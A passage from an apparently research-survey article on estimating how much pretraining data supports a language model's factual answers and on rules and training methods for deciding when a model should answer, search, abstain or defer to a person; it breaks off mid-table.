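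Counting pairs of names still misses many errors. Min and colleagues examined false sentences in a model's wrong answers to questions that require several facts. The count caught 47% to 52% of these sentences, depending on the question set, by finding two names that never appear near each other in the corpus. Of the errors it missed, 59% to 68% gave the wrong relation between names that do appear together.

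Searching for the exact phrase that joins the subject, relation and answer raised the share of false sentences caught to 77–81%. But a true statement in unusual wording would also fail this test, for the same reason that so many of Zhang and colleagues' sequences had a count of zero. Min and colleagues looked only at false sentences here, so their figures don't show how many true ones each check would flag.

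The type of question probably matters too. Ni and colleagues' questions come from database entries, with one relation per set, so the two names to count are always clear and the network can learn a suitable cutoff for each relation. Natural questions mix many relations, and some have no obvious pair of names. This would probably reduce the gain, since AUROC rose by about 0.04 when the network was trained and tested on the same relation, but by 0.02 when the relation changed.

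Neither study separates the effect of counting pairs from the effect of using simple questions. A test that did so would count pairs for natural questions and combine the counts with the model's confidence. Much of the data for this test exists, because Kandpal and colleagues have already linked the TriviaQA questions to documents in several training corpora.

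## Whether a model can estimate its own data support

The counts in the previous section came from Wikipedia or a training corpus. A model answering from memory can search neither, so it would need *self-estimated support*, an estimate of its data support made without seeing the text. A system could get this estimate by asking the model how common something is, by reading the model's internal states as it processes the question, or by inferring it from the model's behavior, such as how readily it declines to answer.

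A model could estimate its data support for a name or for a fact. Support for the fact predicts accuracy better, but most of the encouraging results so far concern names.

### Asking the model

Ni and colleagues had each of their six models estimate the popularity of the question's subject, the popularity of its own answer, and how often the two appear together. They then used these estimates instead of the figures from Wikipedia and Wikidata as input to the same kind of small network as before.

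| Information used | Correct accept-or-reject decisions |
|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 77.08% |
| Confidence and self-estimated co-occurrence | 78.15% |
| Confidence and all three self-estimates | 79.02% |
| Confidence and co-occurrence in Wikipedia | 82.62% |
| Confidence and all three external figures | 83.72% |

The three self-estimates added 1.9 percentage points, 29% of the gain from the external figures. Self-estimated co-occurrence, the closest of the three to data support, gave only 19% of the gain from the real count. The self-estimates also did not reduce overconfidence further than rescaling alone. With them, average confidence in wrong answers was slightly higher, at 0.314.

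On film questions, self-estimates raised correct decisions from 82.0% to 86.8% for Qwen2.5-7B but lowered them from 78.6% to 75.2% for ChatGPT. A network can learn to ignore a useless input, so the drop may only reflect a shortage of training examples, since ChatGPT gave few wrong answers about films. But averaged over all three question sets, self-estimates still did not improve results for ChatGPT, the most accurate model.

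Much of the external count's value for films seemed to come from its use as a fact check. A self-estimate can't serve this purpose, because a model that wrongly names someone as a film's director will presumably also estimate that the two names often appear together. The results fit this explanation, since self-estimates kept 17% of the gain from external figures for films and 42% for birthplaces, where the external count was a poor fact check. The 42% figure is rough because the gains for birthplaces were small.

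### Popularity judgments and real counts

Mozafari and colleagues tested directly whether a model's judgments follow how often names appear in its training text. They used OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the 2,000 entities whose names they had counted in the models' training corpus.

In one method, a model rated an entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged three ratings. In the other, the model saw two entities of the same type and chose the more popular one, with the majority of three replies deciding. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each entity *i* a strength *s* such that:

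P(i chosen over j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

If Dante has a strength of 9 and Cecco a strength of 1, the model should choose Dante 90% of the time. The table shows each method's rank correlation with the real counts, averaged over five entity types.

| | All entities | Most mentioned | Least mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Ratings, 7 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
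| Choices, 7 billion | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Ratings, 32 billion | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Choices, 32 billion | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

Nearly all of the high correlation in the first column could come from separating the two groups, as with page views. The last column matters more for long-tail questions. The larger model's choices do better than page views there, but a rank correlation of 0.31 means putting only about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Among rarely mentioned people, the correlation was just 0.14, so two obscure poets would be particularly hard to rank. Products were the easiest, at 0.48.

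Choosing between two names may be easier for a model than using a 1,000-point scale consistently. But comparing the two methods isn't quite fair, because the ranking compared each entity with 399 others, while each rating came from three replies. To reduce computation, a deployed system could compare a new name with a short list of names whose counts are known.

### Linear relations inside a model

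Internal states may contain information about frequency that a model doesn't report when asked. Merullo and colleagues looked for it in the way models get from a subject to an answer. When OLMo reads "John Lennon is a lead singer of", a middle layer holds an internal state *s* for Lennon. Later layers turn it into a final state *o*, from which the model predicts "The Beatles". The full computation, *F*, is complicated, but for some relations a much simpler function gives nearly the same result:

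F(s) ≈ W·s + b

This function is a *linear relational embedding*. The matrix *W* and vector *b* are the same for every subject in the relation. To find *W*, the researchers measured how much the final state changes when the subject's state changes slightly, averaged this over eight examples, and adjusted the scale. The same *W* and *b* should map other singers to their bands.

The main measure of the function was its *causality* score, the share of cases in which an edit based on the function changes the model's answer as intended. For example, an edit to the state for Miles Davis should change the model's answer about his instrument from trumpet to guitar. A second score, *faithfulness*, measures how often the function gives the same answer as the model.

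The 0.82 correlation mentioned earlier is between a relation's causality score and the average co-occurrence count for its subject-answer pairs, so it compares relations such as "capital city" and "mother", not single facts. Causality was usually above 0.9 once the average count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The threshold was about the same early and late in training.

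A model can recall facts correctly even when the linear fit is poor. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average and the causality score was 44%. Most stars in the test could still be long-tail subjects whose constellations the model happened to learn.

### Predicting frequency from the linear fit

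Merullo and colleagues then tried to predict how often names appear in the training text from the quality of the fit. They used a *random forest* of 100 decision trees, which averages the trees' predictions. Its inputs were faithfulness, causality, two variants of these scores, the log probability of the correct answer, and the language model's accuracy. They trained it on all but one of the relations and tested it on the remaining one.

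For OLMo-7B, about 70% of the predicted answer frequencies were within a factor of ten of the real count. The average error on a natural log scale was 2.1 (a factor of about 8) with the linear-fit scores and 4.2 (a factor of 67) without them. Predictions of how often the subject and answer appear together were much less useful. The linear-fit scores reduced the error only from a factor of 10 to a factor of 7, and the predictions were still not clearly better than always guessing the average count.

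A method trained on one model could help estimate frequencies for another model whose pretraining corpus is not public. The researchers tested this by training the method on OLMo and predicting frequencies for GPT-J, and the reverse, after adjusting for the size of each corpus. The table gives the share of predictions within a factor of ten of the true frequency.

| | Linear-fit scores | Log probability and accuracy | Guessing the average |
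|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's frequency, OLMo to GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Answer's frequency, GPT-J to OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject with answer, OLMo to GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject with answer, GPT-J to OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

Only the first row shows a large advantage over guessing, since the standard deviations are 7 to 17 percentage points. The percentages for pairs are higher mainly because most pair counts are close to the average, which makes the average a good guess.

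Single predictions can be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text. The method estimated 5,826 from the question about Prince William's mother and 131 from the one about Prince Harry's, although she is the answer to both.

The method also needs inputs that a deployed system usually lacks: the model's internal states, eight examples of each relation, and real counts for at least one model. A developer could prepare these in advance, but the method also uses the correct answer to the question, which the system is trying to find. It could use the model's own answer instead, though Merullo and colleagues didn't test that. Even then, the method is best at predicting the answer's frequency, which doesn't help to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

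### Features for known and unknown names

A system can look for signs of familiarity in a model's internal states without knowing the answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for these signs in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using questions about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

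They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that describes an internal state as a combination of a few *features* chosen from thousands, many of which have a recognizable meaning. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group of names than the other:

separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

To find features that detect unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They then ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name and chose the top ones, so a feature that worked only for athletes would rank low. One of the chosen features responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

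The researchers strengthened or removed these features to test whether the model uses them. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player. Removing the feature from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model.

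The researchers found the features in the base model, before any chat training, so name recognition seems to come from pretraining. Chat training then links it to refusals, but only weakly. When they asked the chat model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Reading the features could therefore be a better way to estimate whether the model knows a name than asking it.

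### Is familiarity a matter of degree?

Support ranges from zero to millions of documents. Two studies of Polish names test how finely a model's internal signal tracks this range, beyond separating known from unknown. The first, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), tested four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For each of four types of name (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), it used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones.

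The signal was how concentrated the model's internal activity was at the end of the question, before it began to answer. This separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. It separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well, so it wasn't merely detecting odd-looking inventions. Name length in tokens explained little, with an AUROC of at most 0.68 for athletes.

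These groups are at opposite ends of the scale, which makes the task easy. The second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), used 1,200 real names spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to separate the best-known names from the invented ones, then checked whether the probe's scores also rose with page views among the real names.

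The average rank correlation was higher in models trained heavily on Polish. It was 0.57 for the largest Bielik model and 0.28 to 0.36 for the PLLuM models, which are Polish versions of other developers' models. It never exceeded 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3, although probes could still distinguish real names from invented ones in those models.

The PLLuM models have the same architecture and number of parameters as the originals, but further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 for one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 for another. Perhaps a model can rank names only in areas that its training data covers heavily. Polish Wikipedia page views may also be a poor measure of what Gemma-4 and Qwen3 were trained on. Their scores might track their training data well without matching the page views.

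In Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B, the familiarity score still helped predict errors after Brzezinka controlled for page views and type of name. The score therefore contains information beyond a rough measure of fame, but this analysis didn't control for the model's confidence.

### Behavior on invented terms

A system without access to a model's internal states has to rely on the model's outputs. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested whether a model's responses to nonexistent things predict its responses to rare real ones. They created more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Battle for Wagner". They kept only those that never appeared in a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens.

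They then measured how often models abstained when asked about invented concepts and about real concepts that were either rare (at most 15 occurrences in the corpus) or common (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, the abstention rate for invented concepts correlated more strongly with the rate for rare concepts (0.755) than with the rate for common ones (0.322).

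Developers can use this to test how a model handles obscure diseases before release, by inventing thousands of diseases instead of finding real ones and checking the answers. But the correlation is between average rates, so it doesn't show whether a particular disease is rare. A generally cautious model would abstain often on both invented and rare concepts even if it couldn't tell one disease from another.

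The wording of a question also changes the response. Six models wrongly accepted an invented concept in 16% of cases when asked whether it existed, but in 33% when asked what it meant. The reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, at its low reasoning setting, accepted invented terms in 4% of cases when asked whether they existed and in 73% when asked about a place, as in "Where was X discovered?". A model can therefore detect that a term is unfamiliar and still answer as if it were familiar. Asking first whether the subject exists might catch some of these errors, but not errors about real but obscure subjects, such as a little-known poet.

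The probability a model gives to a name is a signal for individual names. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) defines familiarity as the average log probability of the name's *L* tokens, without any question around it:

familiarity = (1/L) · Σ log P(token | earlier tokens in the name)

A signal based on the probability a model gives a name had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with Wikipedia page views over 22 models, and the correlation was never below 0.51. The signal takes little compute, but a name made of ordinary words, like the band Love and Money, may get a high probability from a model with no training data about the band. Page views are also a poor measure of how often obscure names appear in training data, so the result doesn't show how well the signal would rank them.

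Extending this method from names to facts in the most obvious way would only measure the model's confidence, which self-estimated support is supposed to supplement. For example, it would measure the probability the model assigns to "Siena" after a question about Cecco's birthplace.

### A famous name and an obscure fact

Far more documents give Dante's birthplace than his mother's name. When someone asks a model for her name, a signal that responds only to Dante's name would indicate that the subject is familiar, even though the model might invent an answer.

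This gap is large in the Bielik models. Every model's internal activity separated famous athletes, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, almost perfectly from invented ones. Brzezinka also asked each model five times to say in one sentence who each athlete was.

| Parameters | All five answers correct, strict grading | All five answers correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
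| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

The smaller models often identified the athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. Strict grading also penalized some answers just for being cut off, but even under lenient grading the smallest model failed on 36 of the 42 athletes it evidently recognized. Across all 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the four models refused only twice.

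Among the famous athletes, the concentration of internal activity separated right from wrong answers no better than the model's uncertainty about its first word. Agreement among five sampled answers did better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87, but was worse than internal activity at detecting invented names. This suggests that familiarity and ordinary confidence contain different information, and that familiarity is of little use for predicting errors once the name is famous.

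Familiarity with a name can even cause the error. Brzezinka cites work that traced the internal steps behind a model's answers and found that "known answer" features can misfire, leading a model to invent an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead to a refusal are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he didn't write. Weakening the "known answer" features enough made it decline instead. It declined without any intervention when asked about a less famous researcher.

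A signal read after the whole question might do better, because it can reflect Dante's mother as well as Dante. Ferrando and colleagues found such a feature in a small Gemma chat model. It tends to respond to text about undisclosed or unknown information, and it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. They didn't test whether it adds information beyond the model's confidence, or whether it works for obscure facts about famous subjects in particular.

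A model could also compare facts instead of names. It could probably tell whether more pages give Dante's birthplace or his mother's name, even without knowing her name, because few people write about the mothers of medieval poets. None of these studies tried this. The two that estimated support for a subject and answer together had the weakest results. The estimates from Ni and colleagues' models gave only a fifth of the gain that real co-occurrence counts gave, and Merullo and colleagues' method was hardly better than guessing the average.

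### Can a model know how little it has read?

Relying on a model to estimate its own data support seems somewhat circular. A model trained on three pages about a poet learns very little about him, and it doesn't learn the number of pages either, because pretraining rewards it only for predicting text.

But it's possible to notice that something is unfamiliar without knowing anything about it, as when a person can tell that they have never heard of Angiolieri. Similarly, the smallest Bielik model gave no fully correct answers about the famous athletes, but its internal activity separated them from obscure ones almost perfectly. The features that respond to "Michael Joordan" are another example, because there are no facts about him to know.

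This answers the objection for names that are clearly familiar or clearly unfamiliar, but not for those in between. When the larger OLMo model compared rarely mentioned entities, it put only about 60% of pairs in the right order. That may not matter for a small model, which would probably get a fact wrong whether it had three relevant documents or 300. But a large model may have learned most facts with 300 documents and few with three, so predicting its errors depends on telling these cases apart, and models seem to be least accurate at such comparisons.

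Checking for familiarity also works less well for facts. A model needs an answer before it can check whether the subject and answer are an unfamiliar pair, and it gives that answer because it finds the pair likely. If it wrongly says that Cecco was born in Florence, the pair may well seem familiar because the two names appear together.

A self-estimate might also reflect what the model has retained rather than what its training data contained. If a hundred pages gave a poet's birthplace but the model can no longer recall it, a low estimate would undercount the pages but still correctly warn that the model may get the answer wrong. However, such an estimate is likely to overlap with the model's confidence. Ni and colleagues found that self-estimates added a gain of about two percentage points once confidence was taken into account.

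## Using support to decide when to defer

A system that can estimate the support for each answer, from counts or from the model itself, still needs a rule to decide whether to give the answer, search, ask a person or say nothing.

### The deferral rule

Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right, and *h* the probability that a person's answer is right. A right answer gains 1, a wrong one loses *L*, and asking the person costs *c*. The average gains are:

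model answers: p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L

person answers: h(1 + L) − L − c

The model should answer when the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

p ≥ h − c / (1 + L)

If *h* is 0.6, *L* is 1 and *c* is 0.2, the threshold is 0.5. In the test by Kandpal and colleagues, the largest BLOOM model correctly answered about 25% of questions that had around 10 relevant pretraining documents and about 55% of those that had around 10,000. The system should therefore defer on the rare questions and answer the common ones. Deferring raises the average gain on the rare questions from −0.5 to 0, but would lower it on the common ones from 0.1 to 0.

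Asking the person in this example gains exactly nothing on average, so saying "I don't know" would do equally well. A system that can also abstain or search has to compare the model's answer with the best of these alternatives. If the average gain from the best alternative is *v*, the model should answer when:

p ≥ (L + v) / (1 + L)

If the only alternative is to say nothing, *v* is 0 and the threshold is L / (1 + L). If the alternative is to ask a person, *v* is h(1 + L) − L − c, which gives the first rule again.

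A larger penalty for mistakes moves the deferral threshold closer to *h*, because the penalty for asking a person matters less by comparison. If *L* rises from 1 to 9, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.58, and the model should no longer answer even the common questions. But deferring to a person who is right 60% of the time would now lose 3.2 points per question on average, so the system should not answer at all.

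The rule doesn't include the number of documents, so support can only help by improving the estimate of *p* or *h*. Suppose half the questions are rare and half common, and the BLOOM model reports a confidence of 0.4 for all of them, which matches its average accuracy. A system that relies only on this confidence would defer on every question and gain nothing. If it also used support, it would answer the common half, and the average gain would rise to 0.05.

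If *p* and *h* both fall by the same amount as a fact gets rarer, low support is no reason to ask the person.

### Searching when the subject is obscure

Adaptive Retrieval, an early working system described in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used support to decide when to search. It searches Wikipedia if the subject's page views are below a threshold, and otherwise lets the model answer from memory. The researchers chose a threshold for each relation to maximize accuracy on a separate set of questions.

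The best version of Adaptive Retrieval used GPT-3 and answered 46.5% of PopQA questions correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than any policy that treated all questions alike. It combined a search program with background passages that GPT-3 wrote itself before answering. Adaptive Retrieval also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half, because the model processes less text when the system skips the search.

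Choosing when to search can improve accuracy because searching sometimes makes a model's answers worse. The table shows how GPT-3 did on PopQA with and without a retrieved passage.

| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Always searching raises accuracy from 34% to 41%, but on 10% of questions it turns a correct answer from memory into a wrong one. The retrieved passage contained a correct answer for only 14% of those questions, compared with 88% of the questions that searching corrected. A system that always chose correctly between memory and search would score 51%. Adaptive Retrieval achieved about half of the possible gain over always searching, but this comparison is rough because its best version also used passages the model wrote itself.

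The benefit was much smaller for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Labruna, Campos and Azkune (2024), in *When to Retrieve*, applied the method to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The best threshold was 707,000 monthly page views, which sent 99.86% of questions to the search program. Under the deferral rule, this can happen when searching beats the model's memory at almost every level of popularity, because knowing the popularity then rarely changes the decision.

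Labruna and colleagues also trained the same model to decide when to search. They had it answer tens of thousands of questions from memory, then trained it to give the answer where it had been right and to output a marker requesting a search where it had been wrong. On PopQA, the best version requested a search for 84% of questions and got 37.3% right, compared with 36.8% for the popularity threshold. The test had about 3,600 questions, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

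The trained model was good at choosing when to search. On questions where it requested a search, it got 33% right with the retrieved passage, while a version trained to rely on memory got 10% of the same questions right. On questions it chose to answer directly, it got 63% right, while a version trained always to search got 58%. It also requested searches more often for less popular subjects, although the researchers never gave it page views. A model can apparently learn some of the information that popularity provides from practice on its own mistakes.

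The quality of the search limited both methods. On SQuAD questions, the trained model got 89% right when it had the passage that came with the question, but only 22% with the passage the search program found. When searches are this poor, searching helps little on average, and a system should rely on the model's memory more often.

### Searching when the corpus has no support

Page views measure only the popularity of a question's subject. Min and colleagues built QuCo-RAG, which uses counts from a training corpus to check both the question and the model's answer. Before the model writes, the system counts how often each name in the question appears in the corpus, and searches if the average is below 1,000. As the model writes, a small program extracts the subject, relation and object of each factual sentence. If the subject and object never appear within 1,000 tokens of each other in the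 corpus, the system searches again and has the model rewrite the sentence.

The QuCo-RAG paper compares its method with several systems that use signals from inside the model to decide when to search. FLARE searches when the model assigns a token a low probability. DRAGIN combines the model's uncertainty with a measure of its attention to each word. The table shows the share of questions that an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters answered correctly in four of the eight frequency groups. Each question required the model to combine several facts.

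| Average mentions of the names in the question | No search | FLARE | DRAGIN | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8% | 11.1% | 12.2% | 22.8% |
| 1 to 10 | 11.1% | 13.7% | 13.7% | 28.2% |
| 101 to 500 | 23.2% | 28.3% | 23.7% | 32.8% |
| More than 5,000 | 25.9% | 27.8% | 29.6% | 42.6% |

On the rarest names, the two systems that rely on the model's own signals did little or no better than no search. QuCo-RAG did much better, but its gain was about as large for the most common names. This suggests that much of its advantage comes from checking whether the names in an answer appear together, which can reveal errors about famous subjects too. Removing that check lowered overall accuracy by 5.1 points, while removing the initial check of the question lowered it by 2.5.

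Some of QuCo-RAG's advantage may come from better searches rather than better decisions about when to search. In one example, FLARE and DRAGIN included the wrong director's name in their search queries, so the results didn't help. QuCo-RAG leaves out the doubtful answer and searches only for the subject and relation. It also searched more often, 2.6 times per question compared with 1.0 for FLARE and 1.3 for DRAGIN. The number of searches can't be the whole explanation, because a system that searched after every sentence, about five times per question, got only 21% right overall, compared with 33% for QuCo-RAG. A fairer test would give every system the same kind of query and change only the signal that triggers the search.

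The test also provides little guidance on where to set the frequency threshold. Any value from 1,000 to 10 million gave nearly the same accuracy, perhaps because about three quarters of the questions had frequencies below 1,000.

A developer can use this method without the model's own training corpus. With the OLMo 2 corpus as a stand-in, QuCo-RAG raised GPT-5-chat's accuracy on the same questions to 59.7%, compared with 51.0% for the best alternative. A local index of the corpus needs about 28 terabytes of disk but no graphics processors.

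### Training a model on corpus counts

Counts can also be used to reward or penalize a model during training, so that it doesn't need the corpus later. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CorVer. For each sentence the model writes, a program finds a subject and an object and counts how often they appear together in Wikipedia. A count of zero gives a reward of −0.2, counts of 1 to 4 give −0.1, counts of 5 to 19 give 0, and higher counts give +0.1. The model also gets a reward for a correct final answer.

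These rewards are only a rough guide to the truth. Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand. Of the sentences with a count of at least 20, 81% were correct, compared with 24% of those with a count of zero. The method therefore penalizes some true statements about rare facts, so it also needs the reward for correct answers. Even so, CorVer raised accuracy on all five sets of questions for all six models tested. On PopQA, the average gain was 7 percentage points for the least popular quarter of subjects and 12 for the most popular quarter.

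CorVer trains models to answer better but doesn't encourage them to defer. It penalizes a refusal as much as a wrong answer, so a model that is unsure of a poet's birthplace is better off guessing. To teach deferral, developers would have to penalize admitting ignorance less than answering wrongly, and perhaps vary the difference with the pretraining-data count.

### Learning to defer to people

Research on when to decline to answer a question began long before language models. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces the theory to Chow's work in 1957 and 1970 on the trade-off between errors and rejections. The simplest method rejects every case where the model's confidence falls below a set threshold.

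Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued in 2016 that such a threshold is generally not the best choice unless the model is already the best possible predictor. They proposed training a second function, called a *rejector*, to decide which cases to pass on. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag proposed treating rejection as one more possible answer. For Cecco's birthplace, the system would score "Florence", "Siena" and "ask someone", and choose the option with the highest score.

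Training such a system is difficult because the number of mistakes changes in jumps, while the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Researchers therefore minimize a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate loss*. Much of the theory is about proving that minimizing this loss also leads to the best decisions about when to defer.

Mao extends the theory to several experts, who may be people or stronger models, with costs that can vary from case to case. Abstaining is the special case of a single expert with a fixed cost. In one version, the developer leaves the original model unchanged and trains only the function that assigns each case to an expert. This seems the most practical option for a large language model, and the function could take estimated support as an input.

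None of the studies discussed here has trained a system to defer to people based on estimated support. QuCo-RAG uses counts to trigger searches, CorVer uses them to improve answers, and the theory of deferral covers human experts but doesn't depend on any particular signal. A study that used counts to decide when to defer to people would need their answers to the same questions as the model's, including many rare ones. Collecting these answers could be expensive, because most people would know few of them and the researchers would have to find people who know the rest.

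### Penalizing wrong answers

Training a model to abstain is easier because it requires no data about people. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, use Reinforced Hesitation, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The penalty λ is the same as *L* in the deferral rule. Under these rewards, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.91 for a penalty of 10.

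Simply telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers had little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could decline to answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, even though they got more than 10% of the questions wrong.

Training worked better. The researchers trained versions of a small Qwen model on difficult mathematics problems with different penalties. The last two columns of the table show how many points each version would score per 100 problems, calculated from their results, if each wrong answer lost 1 or 10 points.

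| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

A model trained with a penalty of 10 for errors does best when errors carry that penalty, but it declines too often when the penalty is low. Too high a penalty in training can make a model useless. In an experiment with logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up declining every puzzle.

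The researchers found a similar trade-off on medical questions, but they didn't test whether the models decline more often on rare facts. They tested a form of deferral in which a cautious model passes the problems it declines to less cautious ones. On the mathematics problems, this method reached 90% accuracy with an average of 1.6 attempts per problem.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) instead gives a fixed positive reward for stopping, to represent the value of refusing or deferring. This is equivalent to using the same *v* for every question, which would suit a system that defers to an expert who is equally good at all of them. But experts know some subjects better than others. A historian of medieval Siena, for example, is far more likely to know Cecco's birthplace than the rules of cricket.

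### Better answers or better refusals?

A model trained to abstain can make fewer errors because it has become better at answering or because it has become better at choosing when to decline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two. If *c* is now the share of questions a model answers, the error rate among its answers is:

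error rate = r₀ / c − A − D · (1 − c) / c

Here *r₀* is the original error rate over all questions. *A* is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions the model still answers. *D* is the share of declined questions that the model would originally have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines to answer 30 questions, 24 of which it would have got wrong, so *D* is 0.8. If its other answers stay the same, 16 of the remaining 70 are wrong, an error rate of 23%. If training also corrects seven of those 16 wrong answers without making any right answers wrong, *A* is 0.1 and the error rate falls to 13%.

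One study compared a model trained to abstain with the original model, using a confidence threshold to make both answer the same number of questions. It measured confidence by sampling several answers and checking whether they had the same meaning. With either method, on average about 84% of the declined questions were ones the original model would have got wrong, so the trained model's advantage came from better answers.

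An alternative to training a model to abstain is to train it only for accuracy and then use a separate confidence estimate to decide which answers to give. In one study, the best estimate came from a probe of the model's internal states. With the same number of questions answered, this method's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than that of the best of three abstention-training methods. The advantage is modest, since the probe did better in 17 of 27 comparisons with that method. But a developer can adjust the confidence threshold later without retraining the model, for example when mistakes become more serious.

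Data support would also fit well into this design, because a developer could add it to the confidence estimate without changing the model. But it would be useful only if it improved on an already strong estimate. Every model trained to abstain answered a smaller share of PopQA questions (15% to 46%) than of TriviaQA questions (46% to 92%), which are mostly about better-documented facts. The models seem to have learned to decline more often on obscure subjects without using any data counts, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

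Researchers disagree about how well the reward for abstaining controls a model's caution. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward gives direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the share of questions answered usually changed by less than five percentage points when the reward changed. The two studies used different models, questions and training methods, so both results may be right.

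Training a model to decline more often doesn't necessarily make it better at choosing when to decline. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models trained to abstain and found that they made much the same trade-off as ordinary models. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the training lowered the share of answerable questions it got right from 58% to 25%. Its accuracy on the questions it still attempted fell only from 61% to 57%, so most of the loss came from declining questions it could have answered.

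### Reasoning can make models less willing to decline

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall rare facts, but it can also make models less likely to abstain when they can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. One question gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. Two models trained to reason abstained 24% less often on average than the versions without that training. They often made up the missing information and gave a definite answer, even when their reasoning expressed doubt.

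Letting the models reason for longer raised their accuracy on ordinary problems but generally made them abstain even less. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, though clear instructions helped somewhat.

These models are now old, but a newer test found a similar effect. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave GPT 5.4 images and instructions for a robot. The model should not have followed some of the instructions, such as those that referred to an object that wasn't there, but it abstained less often at higher levels of reasoning. The effect may depend on how developers train models to reason, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models abstained better after training that rewarded shorter reasoning.

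These results don't apply directly to long-tail questions, such as where a minor poet was born, because those questions have answers that the model might recall with more reasoning. A test of rare facts would need to measure both how many more facts the model recalls when it reasons and how many more false answers it gives when it can't recall the fact.

### When people don't know either

Deferring to a person on rare questions makes sense only if the person will do better than the model. People did well on rare questions when Kandpal and colleagues gave them the relevant Wikipedia text, but this only shows that they can find an answer in a text. Most people learn about distant places and minor poets from the same kinds of writing as a model does, and they read far less of it. Without the text, people are probably also less accurate on rare questions than on common ones, and may well be less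 accurate than the model.

The example at the start of this section assumed that the person is right 60% of the time on every question. If the person is right only 30% of the time on rare questions, the threshold for deferring on those questions falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The BLOOM model is right 25% of the time, so using its answer would be better than deferring. But the system should abstain, because the average gain is −0.5 for the model's answer, −0.6 for deferring and 0 for abstaining.

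The right choice therefore depends on who is available. The table shows invented figures for a question about a minor poet, where a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1.

| Who answers | Chance of a right answer | Cost of asking | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 25% | 0 | −0.5 |
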